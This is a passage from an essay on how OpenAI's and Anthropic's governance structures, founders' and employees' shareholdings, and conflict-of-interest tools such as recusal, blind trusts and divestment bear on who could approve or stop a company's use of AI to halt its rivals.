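The campaigners who had fought the original plan called the result a substantial improvement, but Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) also points out weaknesses. Shareholders can remove directors too, by a two-thirds vote, though no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. The promise to assist a rival isn't in the company's founding document, so it may not bind the company. The rule about considering only the mission does not explicitly cover lobbying, so a developer might be free to consider its profits when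 asking the government to restrict its competitors.

The most serious weakness is that the same people sit on both boards. When the new structure took effect, all but one of the Foundation's directors were also directors of the company. The attorneys general required the Foundation to have a second director who was not on the company's board within a year. The shared directors must put the mission first and choose the company's board when they act for the Foundation, but as company directors they must also balance shareholders' interests on everything except safety and security. Not For Private Gain questions whether even conscientious directors could keep the two roles apart.

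### Who enforces OpenAI's mission

Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of the state's nonprofits. The Delaware Department of Justice says that in OpenAI's case those beneficiaries are "all of humanity". OpenAI must give the attorneys general 21 days' notice before weakening the Foundation's rights, and they can hire experts at OpenAI's expense to examine the change.

This is a remarkable job for an official elected in a state of about a million people. Local voters can matter more to such an official than the wider public. In 2002, the charitable trust that controlled Hershey, the American chocolate maker, tried to sell the company. Pennsylvania's attorney general, who was running for governor, won a court order against the sale, and the trust gave up. The main worry was jobs in the town of Hershey. An attorney general might likewise hesitate to oppose a halt that enriched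 a large local employer and hurt companies in China.

Elon Musk also tried to enforce the mission. He sued Altman and OpenAI in 2024, alleging that they had betrayed it by working with Microsoft to make money from OpenAI's technology. He lost in May 2026, which left the new structure in place. Musk had helped fund the nonprofit and may have believed his complaint, but he also owned a competing AI company and stood to gain if a court hampered OpenAI.

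### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic was already a public benefit corporation when it designed its trust. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that this status allows directors to weigh the public interest but doesn't make them accountable to the public or give them a reason to serve it. The trust was supposed to supply both the accountability and the incentive. It owns one special share, which pays nothing and lets it elect four of the company's seven directors.

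The prospectus describes the trustees as "financially disinterested". There are places for five, and four people held them when Anthropic filed to go public, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*:

- Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative
- Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank in Washington
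- Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve
- Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who also advises the US government on national security

Anthropic's board chose the first trustees. Trustees now choose one another by majority vote after notifying a committee of the board. They serve one-year terms that they can renew indefinitely.

The trustees have little direct power over what the company does. Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, reports that under the prospectus they have no authority over daily management or strategy. They must approve certain risk reports, and before the offering they had a right to advance notice of some steps, such as the transfer of a sufficiently capable model. Otherwise they act by choosing and removing directors. Those directors have the ordinary duties of a public benefit corporation's board, so even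 on safety questions they must give some weight to shareholders' returns, whereas OpenAI's directors may give them none.

The trust's majority is also fragile. A director it had elected resigned in May 2026, and the trust had not chosen a replacement by early October, which left three directors elected by the trust and three by shareholders. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a LessWrong post, reports that the charter then in force let the chief executive break a tie if he was a director and had no conflict of interest in the vote. The empty seat had in effect given the chief executive, Dario Amodei, the deciding vote on most matters. Under Delaware law, his shares would not normally have counted as a conflict.

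### How shareholders can overrule the trust

The founders' special share carries 50.1% of the general shareholder vote, enough to decide who fills the other three board seats. A company owned by the seven founders holds the share. If the founders can't reach a majority on how to use it, its votes follow those of the ordinary shares. The share lapses once the founders' company has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days.

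The prospectus calls the founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", according to Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* (2026). But they also have a financial interest. Each owns about 240 million ordinary shares, worth roughly $20 billion at the offer price, which is the same stake the founder holds in the earlier illustration.

The founders can't elect a majority of the board, but Anthropic said in 2023 that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. Its lawyers called this a failsafe that protected shareholders. The forum post *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* quotes both statements and asks how much independence this power leaves the trust. loops found no such override in the charter that Anthropic used shortly before going public, and concluded that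 it must be in the trust's agreement, which Anthropic had not published.

Mowshowitz reads the October 2026 prospectus as letting the founders overrule the trust if the employees join them. Non-founder employees have their own class of shares for decisions like this, and these shares pay nothing and carry votes only on certain matters. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) described them as a planned tie-breaker on some corporate issues.

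Anthropic's founders and staff probably care more about its mission than the average buyer of its shares, so they may be a better choice than outside investors. But if the trustees blocked a profitable decision, two groups with large financial stakes in the company could combine to overrule them. Giving employees voting shares that pay nothing doesn't help much when they also own ordinary shares.

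The trust has no equivalent of OpenAI's attorneys general either. It exists for a purpose, not for named beneficiaries, so its founding agreement has to say who can sue the trustees. According to Anthropic's lawyers, the company can, and so can shareholders who have held a large enough stake for long enough. The *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* chapter objects that shareholders might sue trustees who cost them money but would be very unlikely to sue trustees who let a dangerous and profitable project continue.

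### Amoral drift

The chapter takes its title from a theory by the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales about why companies lose their good intentions. Suppose a bidder offers a shareholder $10,000 more than her shares are worth, and plans to run the company recklessly. She would pay $100,000 to prevent that. But if her shares have only a one-in-a-million chance of deciding the outcome, refusing the offer is worth ten cents to her. So she sells, and the other shareholders do too. Managers who expect this abandon the mission first, to raise the share price and keep their jobs.

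Special boards and voting shares are a good defence against such a bidder, but the *Harvard Law Review* chapter argues that AI companies guarded against the wrong threat. It says the danger comes from "superstakeholders", employees and suppliers who own a share of future profits and whom the company can't do without. OpenAI's employees and Microsoft defeated its board without needing seats on it. OpenAI's valuation had risen from $29 billion to $80 billion in about a year, which nearly tripled the value of employees' shares. Microsoft supplied the computers, and Altman once said that losing them would paralyse OpenAI's work.

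The chapter discusses paying staff more shares if the company meets safety goals, with an outside referee such as Anthropic's trust judging whether it has. It also discusses debt that converts into shares if the company abandons its mission, which would punish the existing owners. According to the chapter, both ideas have problems, because some dangers might appear only long after employees have received their shares, and few investors may want to buy such debt.

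One reply is that money may not explain what happened in 2023. Employees could have been loyal to Altman or angry about an unexplained decision, and the chapter acknowledges that its account is partly speculation. A better reply is that drift towards profit isn't inevitable if an outside official can go to court. Later in 2025, OpenAI gave up its plan to end nonprofit control. But the nonprofit still lost its right to all the profits above the cap, so the attorneys general slowed the drift without stopping it. The chapter concludes that the public should not leave serious risks to companies' private arrangements.

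Defenders of Anthropic's structure say that directors elected by the trust could wait out a fall in the share price, but they might find it harder to wait out the loss of the company's chips. According to Zinner, Amazon owned 14.6% of Anthropic after the offering and Google owned 13.4%. Nvidia, Microsoft and five other suppliers or chipmakers, including Google, bought shares alongside the public. None of these holdings carries general votes, but a supplier's influence doesn't depend on votes. Zinner also notes that there is no evidence that a supplier has used its contracts to pressure Anthropic.

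These suppliers would not all want Anthropic to halt its rivals. Google is one of those rivals, and Nvidia sells chips to most of them, so they might well protect their own business by refusing to support a halt. Employees who own shares only in Anthropic have no such reason to object.

### What foundation-owned companies show

For generations, charitable foundations in Denmark have controlled large companies, including the brewer Carlsberg and the drug maker Novo Nordisk. *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (Thomsen et al., 2018) found that such companies replace their managers less often, borrow less and survive longer than other companies. Other research has found that their profits hold up reasonably well.

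Henry Hansmann and Thomsen also found that companies did better when there was more distance between the foundation and the company's managers, for instance because different people sat on the two boards. OpenAI has very little of this distance. Hansmann and Thomsen also stress that foundation directors should feel like owners, and the *Harvard Law Review* chapter doubts that trustees on one-year terms would feel that way. By the time the chapter appeared, two of Anthropic's first trustees had left and had not been replaced.

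These results are encouraging about patience, because a foundation can wait longer for its money than most investors, but they don't show that a foundation will give the money up. The studies measured things like profitability and survival, and a company that beat its competitors for a century would do well on both.

Novo Nordisk is a warning that a foundation can use its control to make a company compete harder. Its foundation owns about 28% of the shares and holds about 77% of the votes. When Novo Nordisk lost ground to the American company Eli Lilly in weight-loss drugs, the foundation demanded a faster overhaul of the board. In October 2025 the chair and six other independent directors announced that they would leave, and the foundation's own chair took over. The overhaul may have been sensible, and better drugs are good for patients.

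### Is a foundation with shares disinterested?

The OpenAI Foundation would gain far more from a halt than any founder would. If it owned 26% of the company in the earlier illustration, its stake would rise by $780 billion when the company's rivals stopped work. Not For Private Gain warns that the Foundation's warrant for extra shares also gives it a reason to favour speed over caution, which might bias its safety committee.

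An interest can disqualify a decision-maker even when the money goes to the public, as in the Monroeville case. Defenders of the structure could say that the Foundation exists to benefit humanity, so whatever enriches it does too, but that would not rule out a disqualifying interest.

The Foundation therefore has a conflict of interest, although a less severe one than a founder who could spend the money on himself. Anthropic's trust avoids this problem because its share pays nothing. OpenAI could get the same protection by letting the Foundation keep its shares and handing the safety committee to people from outside the Foundation, who would answer to the attorneys general.

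### Stopping a pivotal act, or approving one

| | OpenAI Foundation | Long-Term Benefit Trust |
|---|---|---|
| Financial stake | About 26% in October 2025, with a right to more | None |
| Directors it elects | All | Four of seven |
| Direct power over AI models | Can halt a release | Must approve some risk reports |
| Who can weaken its control | Shareholders, by removing up to a third of directors a year | Founders and employees together |
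| Who can sue to enforce its duties | Attorneys general | The company and some large shareholders |

The Foundation's formal powers make it better placed to stop a pivotal act. Its committee has power over releases, but it also oversees how OpenAI develops and deploys its models and can require other precautions. That wider oversight matters because a company could use a powerful AI against its rivals without releasing it. However, the committee would need to learn of the plan in time, and part-time directors would be supervising thousands of employees.

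Anthropic's trustees would normally have to persuade their directors to act, or replace them. That could be too slow if the company's leaders thought they had only days. The trust's four directors could dismiss the chief executive, as OpenAI's directors did, but they would then need the staff to obey somebody else.

Suppose instead that the company's leaders follow the rules and ask for approval. In the earlier example of false alarms, a company with a profit interest was right about only 21% of the projects it called lethal. Now suppose that it needs the agreement of trustees who judge as well as the impartial evaluator did, confirming 90% of lethal projects and 10% of harmless ones. If their errors are independent of the company's, the chance that a project is lethal when both say so is

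(0.1 × 0.95 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.1) ≈ 70%.

That is a large improvement, but it depends on the trustees forming their own opinion. If they see only the evidence the company selects and always agree with the company, the figure stays at 21%. They would need their own experts and outside sources on the rival's project. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks designed for good corporate governance rather than AI safety, and its current members' careers support his view.

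Even without shares, the trustees wouldn't be impartial in every respect. The trust's purpose is the same as Anthropic's own, and people who appraise a company for a client tend to favour the client even when their fee is fixed. Three of the four trustees have worked for or advised the US government or one of its senators. They might be quite fair about a halt to OpenAI's work but less fair about a halt to the work of Moonshot, a Chinese company.

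Even perfectly impartial trustees could not authorise a halt on humanity's behalf, because humanity never appointed them. Refusing would be easier to justify than approving, because it would only stop Anthropic from doing something that other companies have no right to do either.

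## Divestment, recusal and blind trusts

A trust or a foundation may be able to overrule a company's leaders, but the leaders still own their shares. Governments and courts have long dealt with decision-makers in that position, usually by requiring them to leave the decision to someone else, sell the shares, or hand the shares to a trustee who manages them without telling them how.

### Recusal

Recusal means stepping aside from a particular decision. Under section 208 of the US criminal code, executive branch officials must recuse themselves from any matter that would have a "direct and predictable effect" on their own finances, according to the Office of Government Ethics' *5 C.F.R. Part 2640* (2016). They may not even advise on it. The rule also covers the interests of their spouse, minor children and business partners, and of any organisation with which they are negotiating for a job,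 as PolicyRisk's *§208 Acts affecting a personal financial interest* explains.

Under section 208, an official who owned 2% of one AI developer could not take part in deciding whether its rivals had to stop. But the section doesn't cover the president, the vice-president or members of Congress, who would probably make the final decision on a national halt.

The rule is stricter for judges than for officials, who may usually act despite owning a few thousand dollars of a listed company's shares. Under the official text on GovInfo, any ownership by a judge counts, "however small", except through a mutual fund the judge doesn't manage. An appeals court let Judge Barbier continue hearing a case although he owned debentures (a kind of loan to a company) issued by companies involved in it, but "even a single share" would have disqualified him, according to *Ethics. To recuse or not?* The parties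 can't waive this rule. A judge who discovers a shareholding after doing substantial work on a case may sometimes sell it instead of stepping aside, but only if the case could not affect its value much (PolicyRisk's *Title 28, §455*).

Even a rule this clear depends on people checking what they own. In 2021 the *Wall Street Journal* found that 131 federal judges had heard 685 cases between 2010 and 2018 involving companies in which they or their families held shares. About two-thirds of their rulings on contested motions favoured the family's financial interest, though large companies may win that often anyway. Officials are rarely prosecuted for conflicts of interest. TRAC's *Sec. 208. Acts affecting a personal financial interest* shows two prosecutions in fiscal year 2026, which could mean that officials obey the law or that prosecutors seldom enforce it.

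Recusal may also change fewer decisions than expected. Peter Lurie and colleagues (2006) studied the committees that advise the US Food and Drug Administration on new drugs. Excluding every member with a financial conflict would have made most votes less favourable to the drug but would not have reversed any result.

Recusal would be painless for the founder with 2%, because they would still gain $60 billion if somebody else ordered the halt. But it would be hard to find somebody suitable within the company. The other executives own shares too, and more junior staff may own shares and also depend on the founder for their careers. The rule of necessity would not help, because people outside the company could decide. So recusal works only if outsiders make the decision. The founder could still give them evidence, but should not be their only source of it.

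### Blind trusts

A US official can put investments into a qualified blind trust, run by an independent trustee whom the Office of Government Ethics has approved. The trustee may sell any of the investments and buy others without telling the owner what the new ones are. The owner may ask for cash or say whether they prefer income or growth, but may not discuss particular investments.

A blind trust isn't blind at first, because the owner knows what went into it. Section 208 therefore treats the original assets as the official's own until the trustee reports that they have been sold or are worth less than $1,000. A founder who put a 2% stake into a blind trust would know how a halt would affect it. The founder would still gain $60 billion if the trustee kept the shares, and selling them all would amount to a slower divestment.

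Assets normally have to be free of sale restrictions before they can go into a blind trust, so Anthropic's founders could not easily use one until the limits on selling their shares expire.

The case of Bill Frist, a former leader of the US Senate, shows how a blind trust can mislead the public. In January 2003 he said that, as far as he knew, he owned no shares in HCA, the hospital company his family had founded. About two weeks earlier, a trustee had written to him that more HCA shares had gone into one of his trusts. In 2005 he told his trustees to sell his HCA shares, shortly before bad profit news lowered the price. Investigators closed the case without bringing charges, but he evidently knew more about his holdings than the term "blind trust" suggests.

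### Selling the shares

Divestment removes the founder's direct gain from a halt, but it can be expensive. Founders usually pay almost nothing for their shares, so nearly the whole $20 billion would be taxable profit. At the top federal rate of 23.8%, the founder would owe about $4.8 billion, plus any state tax.

A US government official who has to sell shares can apply beforehand for a certificate of divestiture. If they put the proceeds into government bonds or diversified funds within 60 days, they owe no tax on the gain until they sell those investments. Henry Paulson used this rule when he left Goldman Sachs to become Treasury secretary in 2006 and sold shares worth nearly $500 million. Company founders can't get a certificate unless they join the government, but Congress could extend the rule to anyone who sells in order to take part in a decision about halting AI. Founders who gave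 their shares to charity would also generally owe no tax on the gain, but they would give up the money.

A founder who sells shares can also lose control. Anthropic's founders must each keep 2% of their shares to have a say over the special voting share. For a founder with $20 billion of shares, that 2% is worth $400 million, and its value would rise by $1.2 billion if a halt quadrupled the share price. An Anthropic founder therefore can't give up the whole profit interest without also giving up some power, though losing that power may be an advantage in this context.

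If all seven of Anthropic's founders sold at the offer price, they would need buyers for about $140 billion of shares, far more than the record $81.3 billion the company raised. Investors might also take the sale as a sign that the founders had lost faith in the business. Some founders might leave rather than sell, and the company would lose their expertise.

The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, adopted one of the strictest sets of rules after a 2021 scandal. Robert Kaplan, the head of its Dallas branch, made several stock trades of more than $1 million each in 2020, while the Fed was rescuing financial markets. Eric Rosengren, the head of its Boston branch, traded in property funds. Both resigned, and the Fed's inspector general later found that they had broken no rules but had created the appearance of a conflict of interest.

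Since 2022, the Fed's senior officials have not been allowed to buy individual shares or funds that invest in a single industry. They must generally give 45 days' notice of any trade, get approval for it and hold each investment for at least a year, and they may not trade during periods of financial stress. Disclosures in 2025 showed that Adriana Kugler, a governor who had resigned that August, had breached the ban on individual shares. The breach was easy to identify because the ban applied regardless of what she knew or why she had traded.

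Similar rules would suit AI developers. Without them, a founder who had sold their shares and later foresaw a halt could buy them back just before it.

### Sam Altman's other investments

*Sam Altman says the OpenAI share price will come second* (Dina, 2026) reports that Altman owns no OpenAI shares directly and has only a "tiny, tiny sliver of exposure" through an old investment in Y Combinator. He now regrets having no equity, calling it a "big trust-destroying thing" because most people don't think that way and so doubt his motives. When the interviewer asked whether he did the job for power instead, he said that "would be closer to true".

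Altman owns large stakes in companies that do business with OpenAI. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) names the payments company Stripe, the chipmaker Cerebras and the fusion energy company Helion, whose board Altman chaired until recently. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that he owned about a third of Helion, which is supposed to supply power to OpenAI's data centres. According to Oninvest's *Secret billionaires, Altman's portfolio and Mars*, a list that Musk's lawyers produced in court valued his Helion stake at $1.7 billion, his Stripe shares at $633 million and his stake in Retro Biosciences, which works on extending human life, at $258 million.

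Wallstreetcn's *奥特曼私人提款机曝光，OpenAI埋6650亿暗雷* (2026), a hostile summary of a *Wall Street Journal* investigation, put the Helion stake at at least $4.1 billion after a funding round that June. It also reported that Altman once wanted OpenAI to invest $500 million in Helion but dropped the idea after colleagues objected.

These investments could give Altman a financial interest in a halt even without OpenAI shares. If OpenAI stopped its rivals and took over their customers, it might buy more power from Helion and more chips from Cerebras. A halt that included OpenAI would probably hurt both companies. If a halt that stopped only the rivals raised the value of the three stakes on the court's list by 10%, Altman would gain about $260 million. That is still a lot of money, even though it is less than half a percent of what the founder in the illustration would gain.

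Analytics Drift reports that Altman testified he had recused himself. Recusal is a reasonable way to handle a contract with Helion, because others at OpenAI can negotiate it. A chief executive would find it much harder to stay out of a decision to halt the company's rivals.

Musk's lawyer also challenged Altman for telling the Senate in 2023 that he had no equity in OpenAI without mentioning his indirect interest, according to The Mendocino Voice. The interest was tiny, but leaving it out gave the lawyer a reason to question Altman's honesty.

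### Anthropic's trustees and a White House adviser

Lichtenberg reports that members of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust may not directly own the company's shares. Anthropic instead pays them hundreds of thousands of dollars a year (Weinberg and Pau, 2026, *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*). Now that Anthropic is listed, trustees could still own its shares indirectly through ordinary funds. A trustee with $1 million in a fund that had 2% of its money in Anthropic would indirectly own $20,000 of its shares and gain $60,000 if they quadrupled. The fund would probably lose money on its shares in Anthropic's rivals, though, so this is a minor problem.

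The prospect of a job at the company is a bigger conflict of interest. In August 2026 one of the trustees, the former judge Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, left to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). There is no evidence that the prospect of this job affected what he did as a trustee. But a trustee who hopes to work for the company has a reason to stay on good terms with its leaders. Under Section 208, government officials would have to recuse themselves once they began negotiating for a job. Anthropic could go further and refuse to hire anyone who had been a trustee in the previous few years.

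Governments don't always apply their own rules strictly. David Sacks, a technology investor, became President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. He and his firm, Craft Ventures, sold more than $200 million of cryptocurrency investments, at least $85 million of which belonged to Sacks personally (Weiss, 2025, *U.S. crypto czar's $200 million portfolio held Bitcoin, Coinbase, and Robinhood*). He also sold shares in Amazon, Meta and xAI. But Michigan Public (2025) reported that he and the firm kept more than 400 investments in technology companies with ties to AI.

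In 2025 the White House gave Sacks two ethics waivers, one for cryptocurrency and one for AI. The waivers described his remaining holdings as "not so substantial" that they would influence his work, according to *Silicon Valley's Man in the White House Is Benefiting Himself* (2025). Kathleen Clark, a government ethics expert interviewed by Michigan Public, called them "sham ethics waivers" that lacked rigorous analysis. In a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee, senators complained that outsiders could not check the first waiver's claims because the government had not released his financial disclosure.

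Waivers have a legitimate purpose, because few people understand AI companies without having worked for or invested in them, and stakes in private start-ups can be hard to sell. But an official gets a waiver from whoever appointed them, who presumably wants them in the job. The waiver for cryptocurrency came a month after Trump fired the head of the Office of Government Ethics, according to The Lever's *Trump Issues Ethics Waiver for His AI, Crypto Czar*. An official with a similar waiver for the whole AI industry could own shares in some companies while helping decide which others had to stop.

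### What each device removes

| Device | Money now | Money later | Appearance of bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recusal | Stays, but its owner doesn't decide | Stays | Smaller, if the replacement owns no shares |
| Blind trust | Stays until the trustee sells the original shares | Stays possible | Smaller, sometimes undeservedly |
| Divestment | Goes | Stays possible | Smaller |
| Waiver | Stays | Stays | Unchanged or worse |

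Of these measures, only divestment reliably removes a founder's current financial interest, and it needs further rules to cover future pay. After a successful halt, a grateful board could give a founder who had sold everything new shares worth 0.1% of the company, or $4 billion in the illustration. To prevent this, the founder would have to give up the right to future shares and bonuses before the decision, in a contract the board could not cancel.

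### A standing panel without holdings

If everyone senior at a company has a stake, the alternative is to choose other people in advance and require their consent before the company does anything decisive. A standing panel could meet Saunders's minimum requirement that people without a conflict of interest take part. Its members would own no shares in AI developers or their suppliers, follow trading rules like the Fed's, and agree not to work for a developer for some years after leaving the panel. Several governments could appoint them, so that neither the developer nor any one country chose who would judge it.

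The panel would need the power to refuse. When OpenAI was drafting its safety framework, Saunders was uncomfortable that a group of safety advisers could only make recommendations, which the chief executive could override.

One objection is that a panel would be too slow. The US court that authorises surveillance of suspected foreign agents offers a model for emergencies. The attorney general can approve urgent surveillance first, but must apply to a judge within seven days. A developer could similarly be allowed to interrupt a rival's work for a few days, provided that it did no lasting damage, such as burning the rival's chips. To save time and protect secrets, Saunders also suggests asking people about hypothetical situations before they arise. The panel could work out in advance what evidence would justify a halt.

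Critics also worry that people without a stake would know too little, but drug trials suggest that this problem is manageable. Committees of outside experts review confidential results during a trial and can recommend stopping it, and they normally exclude anyone who owns shares in the sponsor. If too few AI experts had no financial ties, the panel might accept some whose ties were spread across competing companies. Genevieve Pham-Kanter (2014) found that members of the Food and Drug Administration's committees voted for a company's product more often if they had ties only to that company, but not if they also had ties to its competitors.

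Capture is harder to prevent. The surveillance court, which usually hears only the government's side, rejected only 11 of about 33,900 applications between 1979 and 2012, though its defenders say it often makes the government change an application before approving it. A panel that heard only from the developer could also come to approve nearly every request. It should therefore hear from the rival too or, if secrecy makes that impossible, from someone whose job is to argue the rival's case.

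A stronger objection, from people who expect AI to be lethal, is that even a careful panel will sometimes wrongly refuse a necessary halt. In the earlier example, one in ten projects was lethal. Out of 1,000 projects, the company with a profit interest would raise the alarm correctly about 95 and wrongly about 360. A panel as accurate as the impartial evaluator would block 324 of the 360 needless halts, but also nine or ten of the 95 necessary ones. If a single lethal project could kill everyone, the harm from blocking those nine or ten would far outweigh the benefit of avoiding 324 needless halts.

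The trade-off improves if the panel can also order a temporary stop. It could suspend a project on fairly weak evidence while it looks for more, and require much stronger evidence to make the halt permanent. A needless suspension would delay the rival's work by some weeks, and the panel could give the company less reason to ask for one by making it pause its own comparable work for the same period.

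## Staff with shares in the company

A panel or a trust can refuse a halt only if it hears about the plan. Employees would usually hear first, because they would have to write the code, run the models and keep the computers working. If enough of them refused, the company's leaders could not act.

Suppose a halt needs 20 specialists whom the company can't replace, and each independently has a 20% chance of refusing. The chance that all 20 go along is 0.8²⁰, or about 1%. If owning shares cuts each person's chance of refusing to 5%, that rises to 36%. Real colleagues influence one another, so these figures are only a rough guide. AI may also reduce the number of people the company needs. With three specialists, the halt would go ahead 51% of the time even if each had a 20% chance of refusing.

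Shares mainly discourage employees from refusing when their refusal would be effective. The employee in the earlier illustration has $5 million of shares, which would quadruple in value if rivals stopped. The shares would still gain $15 million if the employee refused and colleagues carried on, but not if the refusal prevented the halt. So an employee who cares about the money can stay out of the work without losing the gain, but has a reason not to warn anyone who could stop the work.

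### How pay in shares works

Technology companies typically award shares that vest, or are earned gradually, over about four years. Employees who leave early lose the unvested part. Some awards are restricted stock units, which are promises of shares at a later date, and others are options to buy shares at a fixed price. *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO* (Cameron, 2026) reports that Anthropic's staff hold options to buy shares at an average price of $2.91. At the offer price of $83, the average option was therefore worth about $80.

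Employees of a private company can't sell their shares on a stock exchange, but the company occasionally arranges a tender offer, in which investors or the company itself buy shares from staff at a set price. In October 2025 more than 600 current and former OpenAI employees sold $6.6 billion of shares this way, an average of about $11 million each. The Decoder's *OpenAI's internal share sale minted roughly 75 multimillionaires* reports that about 75 of them sold the maximum of $30 million, and that sellers had to have held their shares for at least two years. OpenAI itself bought about $7 billion more in August 2026, according to CTech's *OpenAI lets employees cash out $7 billion as IPO plans remain uncertain*. Employees also keep receiving new stock as part of their pay, which averaged $1.5 million per employee in 2025, according to Fortune (2026).

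The sums at Anthropic are larger. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026) multiplied all outstanding staff options and stock units by the offer price, which gave an average of about $43.9 million for each of 5,300 employees. This figure includes unvested awards and ignores tax and what staff must pay to use their options, but it also leaves out shares that employees already own. Holdings vary widely. Cameron cites an estimate that up to 2,800 employees have more than $10 million and 600 early ones have more than $100 million, while Fore (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth*, puts the number with more than $100 million at 400 or more.

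After a public offering, lock-up agreements stop insiders from selling everything at once. Anthropic's non-founder staff could sell up to 10% of their stock on the first day, Fore reports, and can sell another 35% after the company publishes its 2026 results. Until then, most of their wealth depends on Anthropic's share price. On the second day of trading, according to MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026), the price fell from $97.17 to $88.30, which took about $25 billion off the value of the staff's options and stock units. A halt that quadrupled the offer price would add about $700 billion.

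Selling would reduce this interest, but not everyone wants to sell. When Anthropic staff could sell shares earlier in 2026, they sold less than the $5 billion to $6 billion investors reportedly wanted to buy. 金融界's *传OpenAI回购70亿美元员工持股为潜在IPO做准备 估值维持8520亿美元* (2026) suggests that some expected a higher price after the public offering.

### The letter of November 2023

After OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman in November 2023, at least 725 of about 770 employees (94%) signed a letter threatening to leave unless he returned and the directors resigned, according to Good Morning America's *Hundreds of OpenAI workers threaten to leave after Sam Altman ousted* (2023).

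Many of them were also about to become rich. The investment firm Thrive Capital was leading a tender offer that valued OpenAI at $86 billion and was due to close within weeks. The dismissal put the sale in doubt (Clark, Holmes and Victor, *OpenAI’s $86 Billion Share Sale in Jeopardy Following Altman Firing*). Thrive pressed ahead, assuming it could bring Altman back, according to South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits*. The sale was back on after he returned, for up to $1 billion of stock and possibly more (Heeter and Clark, *Thrive-Led OpenAI Tender to Continue After Altman Returns*). A $1 billion sale would have averaged about $1.3 million per employee.

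DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip* (2023) summarises interviews in which current and former staff said that few people wanted to work for Microsoft, partly because they feared losing money, although Microsoft had publicly offered to match their pay. If their account is right, many who signed the letter were bluffing about moving to Microsoft and wanted the old OpenAI back at its old valuation.

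But people could have signed out of loyalty to Altman or anger at the board's silence, without thinking about the sale. The letter's signatories accused the directors of being unable to oversee the company. Ilya Sutskever signed it although, as a director, he had voted for the dismissal. And when nearly everyone has signed a letter, the rest feel pressure to sign too.

The company's rapid growth also makes it less likely that the sale alone explains the signatures. OpenAI had about 375 employees in January 2023, so at least 350 of the signatories had joined since then. They would have had few or no vested shares to sell, but their unvested shares would have been worth little if the company collapsed.

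The episode doesn't show which of these motives drove staff, because all of them favoured Altman's return. A better test would be a decision in which staff trusted the board but stood to lose money by supporting it. Whatever their motives, staff could use the same threat against a board that tried to halt profitable work.

### Silence as a condition of keeping shares

In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had been asking departing staff to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or mention that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign could lose their vested equity.

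Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher on OpenAI's governance team, had left that April because he no longer trusted the company to behave responsibly as it approached AGI. He refused to sign, although his equity was reportedly worth about $1.7 million and made up about 85% of his family's wealth.

Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the clause allowing it to. Vox then published company documents that contained such terms and carried his signature. Within days, OpenAI told former staff that it would not cancel their vested equity and released most of them from the ban on criticism. The threat may have deterred criticism even if OpenAI never carried it out, but nobody can count the criticisms people withheld.

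OpenAI could also put pressure on current and former employees by controlling who could sell shares in its tender offers. Shares they couldn't sell were of little help with expenses such as a mortgage. Former employees could sell up to $2 million in shares and current employees up to $10 million, until OpenAI agreed in June 2024 to treat both groups the same. Anthropic had also used non-disparagement clauses in some severance agreements. In July 2024, it said it was removing them and would not enforce them against anyone who raised safety concerns.

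### Stock options and whistleblowing

*Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting* (Call, Kedia and Rajgopal, 2016) examines whether companies that misreport their finances give ordinary employees more stock options. Fraud usually inflates the share price, so an employee with options loses money if someone exposes the fraud.

*Shares in return for silence* (Human Resources Online) describes a study of 784 shareholder lawsuits against 663 American companies between 1996 and 2011. Researchers compared these companies' option grants with those of similar companies, and with the same companies' grants in other years. Fortune (2017) reported that companies granted 14% more options while they were allegedly misreporting, and that grants fell by 32% afterwards. Companies where no insider exposed the misreporting had granted options equal to 2.44% of their stock, which was 78% more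 than the 1.37% at companies where an employee blew the whistle.

In a published reply, Sloan (2016) called the evidence largely circumstantial and in some respects puzzling. A company that exaggerates its profits looks as if it is growing fast, and fast-growing companies tend to grant more options anyway. The sample also contains only companies that were sued. If options kept staff quiet so well that a fraud never came out, that fraud would not be in the sample, and the study would understate the effect.

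*How Stock Options Influence Whistleblowing Intentions* sets out an argument for the opposite effect, that people who own stock should want to stop a fraud before it ruins the company. The argument applies to some dangers from AI. An employee who thinks the company's next model might cause a disaster has a financial reason to speak up, since the disaster would probably make the shares worthless. The employee has no such reason to object when the company plans to halt its rivals, because the rivals' shareholders would bear the loss.

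### Staff who spoke up

Some employees have accepted large losses to object. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, warning that AI companies were gambling with people's lives. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) puts the audience for his posts at 100 million people. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, quotes him as saying that people under pressure to race "have to cut corners" and reports that he gave up his equity to leave. Kanchwala (2026), in *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*, reports that he was two months away from vesting.

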